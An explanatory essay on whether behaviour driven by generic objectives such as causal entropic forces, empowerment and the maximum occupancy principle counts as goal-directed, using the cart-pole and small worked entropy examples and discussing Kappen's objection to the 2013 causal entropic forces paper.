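# Does behaviour that comes from a generic objective count as goal-directed?

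## The balancing pole and three ways to read it

The cart-pole is a cart that runs along a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The hinge has no motor, so a controller can influence the pole only by pushing the cart left or right. Control engineers have long used the device as a test problem, as have researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its actions by trial and error under a numerical reward. It has since become an example in debates about purpose. A simulated cart can swing the pole up and hold it there even though the quantity its program maximises does not include any measure of balance, and people disagree over whether such a cart has a goal.

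A pole can stay still in two positions. Hanging straight down, it is stable, because gravity pulls it back if it is pushed aside. Straight up, it balances with its weight directly above the hinge, but gravity makes even the slightest tilt grow. For small angles the tilt grows roughly exponentially, at a rate of √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the length of a light pole with its weight at the tip. If a metre-long pole is released one degree from the vertical above a stationary cart, it leans twelve degrees about a second later. To keep the pole up, the cart must accelerate towards the side on which it leans, which brings the hinge back under the weight. The cart must keep doing this because no correction is exact.

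An engineer who wants the pole to stay upright normally writes a reward for it. In *Cart Pole*, a test environment from the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, the pole starts within about three degrees of upright, and at each time step the program chooses whether to push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns one point. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or after 500 steps, so 500 is a perfect score.

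Another setting in the same environment copies the reward that Barto, Sutton and Anderson used in 1983, which is zero at every step except the one that ends the run, where it is minus one. If a penalty counts for one per cent less with each step of delay, a fall after 10 steps carries a penalty of about 0.90 and a fall after 400 steps about 0.02, so the controller does best by putting the fall off. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, got the 1983 controller to work on a physical cart and described its balancing as "a by-product" of avoiding the penalty. So even the engineer's version has a gap between what the reward specifies and what the pole does, but the gap is narrow, because the engineer chose this penalty for arriving when the pole falls.

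### The 2013 claim

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, dispensed with the penalty as well. Their simulated cart received no reward for balancing. A computed force pushed it towards states with a wider spread of possible future paths (they call the measure of that spread causal path entropy), and the cart swung a hanging pole up and kept it upright. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, explained the result for a general audience by saying that an inverted pendulum has more ways to move next than a hanging one. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) reports that a simulated "gibbon" also swung up from a hanging pose and stabilised upright, again with no external reward.

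In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross said of his program, "It actually self-determines what its own objective is," and added that essentially every other artificial intelligence needs somebody to specify a goal explicitly. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) called the models "descriptive rather than explanatory" and said they gave no evidence that a force of this kind exists. That is a fair criticism of the physics, but it doesn't bear on the puzzle about goals, because the force does exist inside the simulation, where the program computes it and applies it to the cart.

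### The basic terms

Whether Wissner-Gross was right depends on what an objective is, and that word belongs with several others.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One policy is to push right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05 when the pole leans right, and the reverse when it leans left. Another is to always push left, which makes the pole fall.

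An *objective* is the quantity that a system's actions are computed or selected to make large. The same cart behaves differently when its objective changes. *Habitats* (2026) describes three cart-pole policies that learned under different rewards. The first reward grew with the speed at which the pole turned, in either direction, and produced a Spinner. The second peaked when the pole pointed straight up and penalised its rotation, which produced a Balancer. The third rewarded a hanging pole and a moderate cart speed. It produced a Stroller, which travels along the track with the pole hanging down, a position that the usual task counts as failure.

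An objective is *generic* if it mentions no particular task or outcome. Causal path entropy is generic, but none of those rewards is. On this usage, Wissner-Gross and Freer, not the 2013 cart, determined the cart's objective when they put path entropy into the program. They did not specify an outcome. The remark to Inside Science is defensible only if "objective" means the upright pole, which was a result of the computation rather than an input to it.

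A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes or to whole histories, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. If every run that ends with the pole up gets 1 and every other run gets 0, a push that leads to an upright ending nine times in ten has an expected utility of 0.9. Assigning numbers to histories allows finer distinctions. If the number is how many seconds the pole was up, two runs with the same ending may score 8 and 55. *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out the usual picture from economics and game theory, in which an agent updates its beliefs on new evidence by Bayes's rule and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. The utility function there applies to the whole trajectory. An objective, as defined above, helps produce the actions, but a utility function need not, since it may be a table of numbers that somebody drew up after watching.

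*Entropy* measures how evenly probability spreads over a set of possibilities. The formula is

H = −Σ p ln p,

which means: multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign. A fair coin gives ln 2, about 0.69. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.33, and a coin with two heads gives zero. Two tosses of the fair coin have four equally likely results and an entropy of ln 4, which is exactly twice ln 2. Entropy can thus accumulate over a series of events, and this is why one can speak of the entropy of the paths open to a cart as well as of a single toss.

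The *horizon* is how far into the future an objective extends. Of two chess players who both want to win, one who looks a single move ahead takes a pawn on offer, while one who looks three moves ahead sees that taking it would lose her queen and leaves it alone. With the cart, Wissner-Gross and Freer obtained their swing-up using a horizon longer than the time the pole needs to swing through a semicircle under gravity. Some objectives have no sharp cut-off and give later events less weight, as the discounted penalty above does. At a discount of ten per cent a step, an event ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

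An *absorbing state* is one that an agent can't leave, and simulations use such states to represent death or failure. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) propose that agents act to maximise the entropy of their future actions and states, with no external reward (the maximum occupancy principle). Death, in their models, is a state in which the only available action is to stay. Because that action has probability 1, the agent gains no action entropy from then on. Without discounting, an agent that picks between two pushes at random for 100 steps accumulates an action entropy of 100 ln 2, about 69, while one that enters an absorbing state after ten steps accumulates about 7. The objective therefore doesn't need an explicit instruction to stay alive, although someone still has to decide which states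 are absorbing.

### Goal, drive or description

The most straightforward reading of the 2013 cart is that it has a goal, which is an upright pole. As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system brings about in varied circumstances by changing its behaviour as needed. The cart seems to fit this definition. When the pole is hanging, the cart makes movements that swing it up, and when the pole is nearly vertical, the cart makes quite different movements that keep it there.

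*Math for AI safety* mentions an old objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs only to the human operator. This objection has some force against the engineer's cart, since an engineer wanted the pole up and wrote a reward for that. It fits the 2013 cart less well, because the cart's makers may have hoped for an upright pole but did not include one in their instruction.

Under two stricter definitions, neither the simulated cart nor the engineer's cart has a goal, so we can't use them to decide whether a generic objective makes any difference. The working definition leaves that open. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that steers behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it and away from what is not. *A Matter of Time* (2026) starts from living things and contrasts a target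 assigned by a designer with an organism's most basic goal, which is to remain a viable unity and is generated by the organism's own organisation. Neither cart has evident mental states, and neither falls apart when the pole drops.

On another reading, the cart has only a drive, whose effects look like goals. A drive is a standing push towards a kind of condition, such as having many options, that names no particular outcome. For example, a woman who likes to be able to travel anywhere at short notice always ends up living near a railway station, but she has no fondness for stations and would move if the trains stopped running. The cart may likewise keep the pole upright only because that position leaves many future motions open. If so, it should abandon the upright position if the physics changed so that another position left more motions open, whereas a cart with the goal of balancing would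 still try to keep the pole upright.

The literature on generic objectives tends towards this reading but doesn't settle on it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their agents' behaviour looks genuinely goal-directed "to the human eye", and that goal-directedness "simply emerges" from the search for resources that keep movement going. Yet they also call the occupation of future paths the goal of behaviour, so they use "goal" for both the generic quantity and the particular things an agent does because of it. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) calls the same agents, which have no tasks, rewards or preferences, "apparently goal-directed". One of the simulations shows why the wording varies. An agent built to vary its actions moves towards food with almost no variation when its energy is low, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues take as a distinct mark of goal-directedness.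 Perhaps a drive, in the right circumstances, produces something that deserves to be called a goal for as long as those circumstances last.

On the remaining reading, the goal is part of the observer's description. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that behavioural measures depend on the investigator's prior assumptions about goals and agents, and that attempts to find goals inside a system depend on how the investigator interprets its internal states. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) goes further, stating that purposeful agents "do not exist per se, they are a mental construct of observers".

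Its example is a gas controlled by Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being from nineteenth-century physics that sorts molecules one by one. An observer who overlooks the demon concludes that the gas wants to shrink, but this description starts to predict badly if the demon stops working at weekends. The observer has invented a purpose, and the invention can still turn out to predict wrongly, so even if goals exist only in descriptions, some descriptions are better than others. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, builds on this point. For someone who accepts this stance, the observer's reading need not conflict with the claim that the cart has a goal.

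### Two questions about "it maximises X"

People who disagree about the pole often conflate two questions. The first is whether the description "it maximises X" is trivial. The second is whether fitting a non-trivial description of that kind is enough to have a goal.

We can describe any behaviour as maximising some function. If we record every push in a run and define a function that equals 1 for exactly that sequence of pushes and 0 for any other, the cart has maximised that function. We can build a function the same way for a cart that drops the pole at once, or for a stone on a shelf. Such a function fits what happened because we built it from what happened, and it predicts nothing further. This report calls such a description a trivial redescription. Whether "the cart maximises path entropy" is a trivial redescription depends on where that function came from and what it rules out.

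Suppose it passes. The hanging pole shows why more may still be needed. If the hinge has a little friction and the cart stays still, the pole comes to rest at its lowest point from almost any position where it is released. "It minimises its potential energy" is a true and useful description, since it predicts where the pole will stop next time. But few people would say the pole has the goal of pointing at the floor.

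Showing that any behaviour maximises something therefore doesn't show that path entropy is an empty description of this particular cart. Path entropy could also predict the swing-up without the cart having a goal. The question of triviality comes first, because an empty description can't support any reading of the cart. The question of what else a goal requires arises only if the description isn't empty.

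## How causal path entropy is said to balance the pole

Wissner-Gross and Freer arrived at causal path entropy by taking the entropic force, a familiar idea from physics, and changing what its entropy measures. They did not derive it from a record of a cart's behaviour. Their formula gives a definite push for every state of the cart and pole. The neurophysicist Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that this push is always zero for the published examples.

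### From arrangements to paths

An entropic force needs no attraction. It arises because some states of a system can occur in more arrangements than others. In a chain of four one-centimetre links, each free to point left or right, six of the sixteen arrangements bring the two ends together, and only one puts the far end four centimetres to the right. When heat jostles the links at random, the ends mostly stay close, and anyone who pulls them apart feels a tug even though no link attracts another. Most of rubber's elasticity comes from this effect. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) gives further examples, including hard spheres that form crystals although nothing binds them.

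Physicists write the force as

F = T ∇S.

Many detailed arrangements of the chain can share the same coarse description, such as the distance between its ends, and S is the entropy of that description. ∇S is the gradient of S, which gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply. T is the temperature, so a hotter chain pulls harder.

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this form and put paths in the place of arrangements. A path is a whole course of events that lasts for a time τ, the horizon. All the paths that begin from the same present state belong together, and their entropy is the causal path entropy of that state:

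S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

This is the formula for the entropy of a coin, with paths instead of heads and tails. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t) if it starts at x(0), averaged over everything its surroundings might do in the meantime. The integral adds up the contributions of all paths, and Boltzmann's constant k_B puts the result into physical units. For the cart-pole, a state consists of the positions and momenta of both cart and pole. The causal entropic force at the present state X₀ is then

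F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), with the gradient taken at X₀.

The force has two free parameters. The horizon τ sets the length of the paths, and T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the force's strength for a given gradient of S_c. Other physicists had already defined entropies over paths, but they used them to describe a system's large-scale behaviour. S_c is defined for each present state, so it has a gradient at the system's current state, which a program can apply as a force.

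Two complaints have been made about the originality of causal path entropy, though neither bears on whether the force can balance a pole. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, says he published the main relations in 2004, for a model in which independent moving particles form an elastic body. He sets the two groups of formulas side by side, and they look alike, partly because taking the gradient of −Σ p ln p always gives a sum of the same shape. But his probabilities concern the state a body is in, whereas those in the paper he comments on concern its possible futures. A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* said that empowerment, which the commenter considered essentially the same idea, was several years older.

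### Where the push comes from

Paths can differ only if something about the future is uncertain. In the simulations, the uncertainty comes from an imaginary heat bath that acts only on the parts that the force can push, which for the cart-pole means the cart. At short intervals the bath gives the cart a fresh random push, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Between these pushes everything follows the ordinary laws of mechanics. Under these assumptions the force becomes

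F = −(2T_c / T_r) ∫ f(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t),

where f(0) is the random push that opens a path and T_r is the temperature of the bath. In words, the program considers many possible futures, each of which opens with a random push to the left or right. It pushes the real cart in the average of these opening directions, with more weight on openings that lead to a greater diversity of later paths. The diversity covers the motion of the pole as well, though the force acts on the cart alone.

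The force vanishes in three limiting cases. If the dynamics are the same everywhere, as for a particle on an endless featureless plane, moving does not change the range of possible futures. If the horizon shrinks to zero, there are no paths to compare. If neither the system nor its surroundings contain any randomness, every state has only one future and an entropy of zero. Wissner-Gross and Freer confined their systems to a bounded region to make some positions differ from others.

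### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force drove a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. The proposed explanation is that the centre is farthest from the walls and so allows the greatest variety of random paths. Under plain diffusion, the particle's average position would also drift to the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

In the second simulation, the cart swung up a hanging pole and kept it upright. The pole's angle kept varying slightly, which Wissner-Gross and Freer compared to the way a standing person sways. Other researchers had already shown that random jolts can help steady an inverted pendulum. The new claim was that possible future jolts, which the program includes in its calculation but does not apply, can also steady the pendulum and raise it from below.

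The remaining two simulations imitate tests that psychologists give to animals. In the tool puzzle, the force acts on a large disc that cannot fit into a tube where a small disc is stuck. The large disc freed the stuck disc by knocking another small disc into the tube, and then pushed the freed disc about. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a handle, and a string wound round a movable bar joins the handles. If the discs pull both ends of the string together, they bring a third disc within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that joint pulling worked much better than pulling on one side, and they staggered the starting positions so that timing mattered. The program computed a separate force for each disc, yet the discs lined up, pushed down together and brought the third disc in. The program contains only discs, which the paper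 describes as an "animal" and a "tool".

Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that an upright pole leaves more paths open than a hanging one because the cart can swing it from the top to any other angle with little energy, while a hanging pole needs a good deal of work before it can point anywhere else. A pole that kept whirling round would also pass through every angle, but it would keep turning the same way, which would limit the range of angular momenta open to it. They call this reasoning heuristic. It rests on a comparison of what the cart can easily do from each position, not on a calculation of S_c for each.

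They also report two conditions for interesting behaviour in all four systems. The horizon must be longer than the system's natural time scale, which for the cart-pole is the duration of the semicircular swing mentioned earlier. The force must also be strong enough that k_B T_c exceeds the typical energy of the system's own motion, which here is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. For a metre-long pole with 100 grams at its tip, that energy is about 2 joules, so T_c must be above 10²³ kelvin. T_c is a setting in the program with units of temperature, not the physical temperature of anything on the cart.

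### Five cells in a row

A much smaller system shows how the calculation works. A walker stands on a line of five cells. At each step it either stays or moves to a neighbouring cell, with each option equally likely. It has two options in the end cells and three in the others. The horizon is two steps, and k_B is 1.

From the centre, the walker has three options at each step. This gives nine paths, each with probability 1/9, so the path entropy is ln 9, or 2.20. From an end cell, the walker has two options at the first step. If it stays, it has two options again, and if it moves inward, it has three. This gives two paths of probability 1/4 and three of probability 1/6, with an entropy of 1.59. The same method gives 2.06 for the cell next to the end.

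The path entropy therefore rises by 0.47 from the end cell to its neighbour and by another 0.14 from there to the centre. Multiplying these slopes by T_c gives a force that points inward and is strongest at the ends, much like the force on the particle in the box. The force also depends on the horizon. With a horizon of one step, the centre and the cells beside it all have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, so no force pushes a walker one cell from the end towards the centre. With two steps, a walker starting there might reach the end and then have fewer options, which lowers the entropy of its starting cell.

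### Kappen's objection

The walker's next step depends only on where it is now, and the same is true of the simulated cart and pole. Kappen starts from this property. In any such system, the entropy of the paths is the sum of the entropies of the single steps, each averaged over the states the system might have reached by then. For example, the end cell's path entropy of 1.59 is the sum of 0.69 for the first step and an average of 0.90 for the second. So path entropy can differ between two starting states only if some steps are more uncertain than others.

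In the systems of 2013, the next state is the one to which ordinary mechanics would carry the system, plus noise from a bell curve. For a single variable, the entropy of such a step is

s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½,

where ν is the variance of the noise. Gravity, the hinge and the speed of the pole don't appear in this formula. They decide where the bell curve has its centre, but they make it neither wider nor narrower. If the noise is the same in every state, every step has the same entropy, and every starting state has the same total. S_c is then exactly as large for a hanging pole as for an upright one, its gradient is zero, and so is the force. Kappen shows that this is true however short the time steps are, as long as they have some length. It also remains true when the noise reaches only some of the variables, as it does with the cart-pole.

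He adds that the published examples are all of this kind. The paper's definition of the random push supports him, since the push's strength depends on the mass, the bath temperature and the length of the interval, but not on where the cart or pole is. The paper's formula for the force also gives zero if every opening push leads to equally diverse futures, because all the pushes then get the same weight and those to the left cancel those to the right.

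The line of cells illustrates the objection if the rules are changed so that every cell has three distinct, equally likely successors. A walker in an end cell can now stay or move one or two cells inward. Nine equally likely two-step paths lead from every cell, so the path entropy is 2.20 everywhere and the force is zero. The original inward push came entirely from the end cells having one fewer option.

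Kappen grants that walls would restore this difference for the particle in the box if they absorbed whatever hit them, because paths would then drop out of the sum near a wall. He says the behaviour would then result entirely from the system's interaction with its walls. But he notes that the collisions are elastic in all the 2013 examples. A particle that would have ended up a centimetre beyond the wall ends up a centimetre in front of it, travelling the other way. Every path that bounces is the mirror image of one that would have passed through, so no path is lost. The paper's derivation does give paths outside the allowed region a probability of zero, but with elastic walls no path leaves that region.

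A more promising reply is that the calculation might leave out some variables. If a program records only some of the variables, the recorded part can depend on its own earlier history, and the entropy of its paths no longer splits into separate steps. Kappen allows that this may explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. He doesn't think it explains the particle in the box or the cart-pole, and he points out that the 2013 paper never mentions hidden variables as a requirement.

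His argument so far treats time as a series of steps. If the steps shrink towards zero, the noise in each one shrinks as well, its logarithm falls without limit, and the path entropy is no longer well defined. The usual remedy is relative entropy, which measures how far one set of path probabilities departs from another:

K = ∫ q ln(q / q₀).

Here q gives the probabilities of paths under the actual dynamics, and q₀ gives them under some reference dynamics with the same noise. K can differ from state to state, and Kappen concedes that its gradient may provide the reported force. In control theory, K measures the control effort needed to turn the reference motion into the actual one. But K has no value until somebody chooses the reference, and the 2013 paper doesn't specify one. An objective based on K would measure departure from a chosen way of moving, which is different from keeping futures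 open.

Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply. Their paper refers to control experiments in a supplement but doesn't describe the results in its main text. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended the paper against the charge that its physics was made up. That defence doesn't answer Kappen's objection, because Kappen accepts the invented rule and denies that it would produce the behaviour.

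### What the programs may be measuring

For time steps of fixed length, the algebra of the objection is short and standard. If the objection fails, the most likely reason is that the 2013 program did not compute exactly what the paper defines. The published film shows the pole going up, so something in that program pushed the cart, and later work suggests what it may have been.

Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, applied the idea to crowds of up to 800 simulated particles. Each particle sampled imaginary random walks from its current position and moved in the directions from which the walks spread out most. When the walks were short, the particles stayed scattered at random. As the walks got longer, the particles formed short chains, then a labyrinth, and finally roughly hexagonal cells. Hornischer and colleagues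 stress that the method requires no specific goal or strategy.

They adapted their derivation from the 2013 paper, but at the end they estimate the probability of a path from the volume it explores. They use the square of the path's radius of gyration as a proxy for this volume. This is the average squared distance of the path's points from their mean position. If the cells of the five-cell line are numbered 1 to 5, the walks 3-4-5 and 3-4-3 both have a probability of 1/9 and contribute equally to the path entropy, but their squared radii are 0.67 and 0.22. A program that uses this score favours walks that spread over more of the line, even where path entropy is the same everywhere, so the patterns aren't evidence against Kappen.

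Scoring only the final states has a similar effect. Under the rules that give every cell three successors, a walker that starts in the centre can finish in any of the five cells, while one that starts in an end cell can finish in only four. The table lists all the entropies.

| Rules and measure | End cell | Next to the end | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, paths of one step | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
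| Original rules, paths of two steps | 1.59 | 2.06 | 2.20 |
| Three successors everywhere, paths of two steps | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Three successors everywhere, final cell after two steps | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.52 |

An upright pole also scores well on a measure of final states, because small differences in angle grow near the top and stay small near the bottom. Rewarding a wide spread of final angles would therefore favour raising the pole, and the heuristic argument about energy may fit this quantity better than it fits S_c.

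Independent attempts to repeat the 2013 results seem to have concentrated on the particle in the box. One hobby project listed on Ecosyste.ms generates random walks and estimates how densely their end points cluster. According to its description, the code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably" and the computed push points the wrong way. In *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, an anonymous writer reports more success with a repaired version of somebody else's program, which steers away from the most common end points. In that version, the particle moves to the centre and stays close to it. The notes give no measurements, so they are weak evidence. Both programs score end points instead of calculating the entropy of whole paths.

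Other programs inspired by the paper have changed the objective more openly. *AutonomousAgents*, by Fishberg, Wong and Huver, steers through mazes by choosing whichever turn leads to the most "acceptable outcomes". Someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, and excluding the rest has much the same effect as an absorbing wall. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes a group that faces a branching tree of futures and maximises entropy by making every path to the last level equally probable. On the original five-cell line, this would raise the path entropy for an end cell from 1.59 to ln 5, or 1.61. The group adjusts the probabilities itself, as agents do under the maximum occupancy principle, so an argument about fixed noise doesn't apply to it.

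### What the cart could be aiming at

If Kappen is right, the cart does not raise the pole in order to increase its causal path entropy. That quantity is the same whatever the cart does, so it can't favour pushing one way over the other. An objective that doesn't produce the behaviour can't be what the behaviour aims at, even if the designers believed they had programmed it. The claim that the cart's goal is an upright pole is less vulnerable to this objection, because it rests on how the cart responds when the pole hangs or leans.

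If the cart has only a drive, the drive must be towards some quantity other than causal path entropy. The spread of final states is a good candidate. It is also generic, since its definition mentions no angle, so the puzzle about the pole remains. The two quantities would favour different behaviour if the random pushes were stronger whenever the pole hung low. A cart that followed causal path entropy would then leave the pole down, but one that followed the spread of final angles could still raise it if the instability at the top made up for the weaker noise there.

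## Other generic objectives on the same pole, and what their set-up specifies

A wide spread of final states can come from chance as well as from choice. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, counts only the part that comes from choice. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe:

E = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A).

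A is a sequence of actions, and O is the observation at the end of it. H(O) is the entropy of that observation, and H(O | A) is the entropy that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a telephone line can carry.

Suppose the walker on the line of five cells can choose its own steps. In two steps it can reach all five cells if it starts at the centre, four if it starts next to an end, and three if it starts at an end. Each sequence of steps has a definite result, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach, which is 1.61, 1.39 and 1.10 respectively. If the controls break and the walker moves at random whatever it chooses, its final cell is still uncertain, but its choices carry no information about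 that cell, so its empowerment is zero everywhere.

An agent built on empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest. It does not add up empowerment over future states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that a simple sum would give the wrong answer, because the information in a two-step path is not always the sum of the information in its steps.

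Their own objective, the maximum occupancy principle, does add up over time. The value of a state s is

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are. The second measures how uncertain the next state is once the agent has acted. α and β weight the two entropies, and γ discounts later steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy under which rarer paths count for more, small changes in probability have smooth effects, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. The theorem determines how to score paths once somebody has listed the possible actions and states, but not which actions and states to list.

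The best achievable value obeys a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{ [ β H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ] / α }.

The outer sum runs over the actions available in s, and the inner sum over the states that might follow. Applying the equation repeatedly from any starting guess always converges to the same solution. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its term in the outer sum, so worse actions are less likely but never have zero probability. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.98, a push is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative if it leads to a state worth 1 more.

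A third objective comes from active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise its expected free energy. When the agent can observe everything, this is

G = E[ Σ ln( p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′) ) ],

where p gives the states the agent expects and q gives the states that count as preferred. If q peaked at an upright pole, the objective would be the engineer's reward in another notation. It comes close to being generic only when q is flat, and even then someone has to say which states it covers.

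### Four agents on one cart

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried these objectives on a simulated cart whose track ends 1.8 units either side of the centre. Fifty times a second, the program takes one of five actions, either pushing the cart left or right with a large or small force or doing nothing. If the cart reaches an end of the track or the pole leans more than 36 degrees, the cart enters an absorbing state, where the only available action is to do nothing. The 36-degree limit is three times the usual one, but a hanging pole is still beyond it, so the experiment gives no evidence about the swing-up of 2013.

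The occupancy agent, with α = 1 and β = 0, used much of the track and kept swinging the pole from side to side. Another agent received one point for every step it stayed alive, whatever the angle of the pole. It held the pole close to upright for most of a long run, because that position is farthest from failure on either side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then made this second agent act at random just often enough to lower its average lifetime to that of the occupancy agent. Its pole still moved through a much narrower range, so adding occasional random actions to a survival policy does not reproduce the occupancy agent's behaviour.

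The empowerment agent looked three actions ahead and held each action for ten time steps, so its horizon was 0.6 seconds. It favoured the unstable upright position, where a small difference in the tilt of a light, metre-long pole more than triples in that time.

This calculation needed noise, which the simulated cart does not have. Without noise, almost every one of the 125 possible action sequences would lead to a different final state, and empowerment would be ln 125 almost everywhere. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the imagined outcomes. The amount of noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

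The free-energy agent looked 200 steps ahead, with q uniform across the living states and close to zero for the dead state. It too avoided large angles. In a deterministic simulation p is always 1, so each step adds −ln q(s′) to the free energy the agent minimises. This amount is the same for every living state and higher for the dead state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that with an unlimited, discounted horizon this agent is equivalent to the one that earns a point for each step alive.

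| Objective | How far ahead | What the pole does |
|---|---|---|
| One point per step alive | discount of 0.98 per step | stays close to upright |
| Empowerment | 30 steps | stays close to upright, with constant correction |
| Expected free energy, flat q | 200 steps | avoids large angles |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | discount of 0.98 per step | swings widely from side to side |

At least three objectives lead to much the same balancing, so an upright pole is poor evidence of which one a cart is running. An objective made of entropy does not guarantee steady balance, as the dancing cart shows. All four carts can be described as keeping the pole within 36 degrees, but the dancing cart can't be described as keeping it upright.

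The comparison is limited because the agents differ in how far they look ahead as well as in what they maximise, and because the researchers who proposed one of the objectives ran all the tests. They report that a longer horizon makes the free-energy agent behave more like the survival agent.

### When an agent prefers to die

The programmer chose the 36 degrees at which all four carts stop. A small example shows how much can depend on such choices. Suppose the occupancy objective has γ = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0, and each action has only one possible result. A state with n equally good actions is then worth ln n plus 0.9 times the value of the next state.

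An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a room where it will have two actions at every step for ever, which has a value of ln 2 / (1 − 0.9), or 6.93. The second leads to a room with eight actions, all of them fatal. If the dead state has a single action, that state has a value of zero, and the second room has a value of ln 8, or 2.08. The policy formula gives the second door a probability of about 1.3 per cent.

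The programmer could give the dead state three actions instead of one, even if all three are just names for lying still. The dead state would then be worth ln 3 / (1 − 0.9), or 10.99, and the fatal room would be worth 2.08 + 0.9 × 10.99, or 11.97. The agent would take the fatal door about 99 times in 100, although its objective and everything that happens in either room before death are the same as before.

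Shortening the horizon can have the same effect, even if the dead state still has only one action. At γ = 0.5, the safe room is worth only 1.39, while the fatal one is still worth 2.08. When γ is below 2/3, the agent prefers the fatal room, giving up a long life for one step with many options.

The first of these tricks does not work on empowerment. If three actions all leave a dead agent where it was, the choice among them carries no information about what comes next, so the dead state has zero empowerment however many such actions the programmer adds. The occupancy objective with β = 0, by contrast, counts each of them as a separate action.

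Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a variant under which the agent doesn't avoid death. It replaces the entropy of the actions with minus their relative entropy, the measure from Kappen's argument, taken here against an even choice among the available actions. The best possible score is zero in every state, dead or alive, and an agent gets it by choosing evenly at random. In their grid world, such an agent soon died. Comparing the agent's choices with a list of actions that stays the same even after death restores the original objective, but they consider that list hard to justify because it includes actions a dead agent cannot take.

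### A survival reward inside the entropy

The formula behind that variant also explains the dancing cart. If n(s) is the number of actions available in state s, and K(s) is the relative entropy between the agent's choices and an even choice among them, then

H(A | s) = ln n(s) − K(s).

While the cart is running, ln n(s) is ln 5, or 1.61. After failure it is ln 1, or 0. The occupancy agent therefore gets 1.61 points for every step it stays alive and is penalised whenever its pushes depart from an even random choice. The comparison agent gets one point for every step it stays alive and has no penalty. Both agents are rewarded for survival, and the dancing comes from the penalty.

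Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe their objective as free of extrinsic reward, which they define as any reward that depends neither on the policy nor on the probabilities of moving between states. By that definition, the term ln n(s) is an extrinsic reward, because it depends only on how many actions the programmer has allowed in each state.

The formula also predicts that, without the limit on the angle, the survival term would be the same whether the pole stood or hung. The agent would then have no reason to hold the pole up, except where a swinging pole might drag the cart towards an end of the track. If the ends of the track were removed too, the best policy would be to push at random for ever. This agrees with Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' remark that their principle amounts to a random walk in open, uniform space. The entropy objective therefore keeps the pole up because the set-up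 makes tipping past the limit fatal.

The limit does not account for all of the behaviour, because the objective also affects what an agent does while it is alive. In another of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot with no reward learned to stand and walk about. The only outside conditions were that it died if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. Those conditions define what counts as staying alive and rule out lying down, but they don't require walking. Agents with a plain survival reward in the same body made much shorter excursions.

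Empowerment on the cart probably depends less on the limit, since it balances the pole because of the physical instability of the upright position. But its horizon and blur are settings too. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues held each action for ten time steps so that empowerment would differ meaningfully between states.

### Actions, variables and weights

The programmer decides which actions to list in each state, and dead states are only the most dramatic case of this. Suppose a cart is in no danger and has five actions, one of which is to do nothing, that all lead to equally good states. The occupancy agent does nothing one time in five. If the programmer lists "do nothing" three times under different names, the agent does nothing three times in seven, although the cart can do only what it could before.

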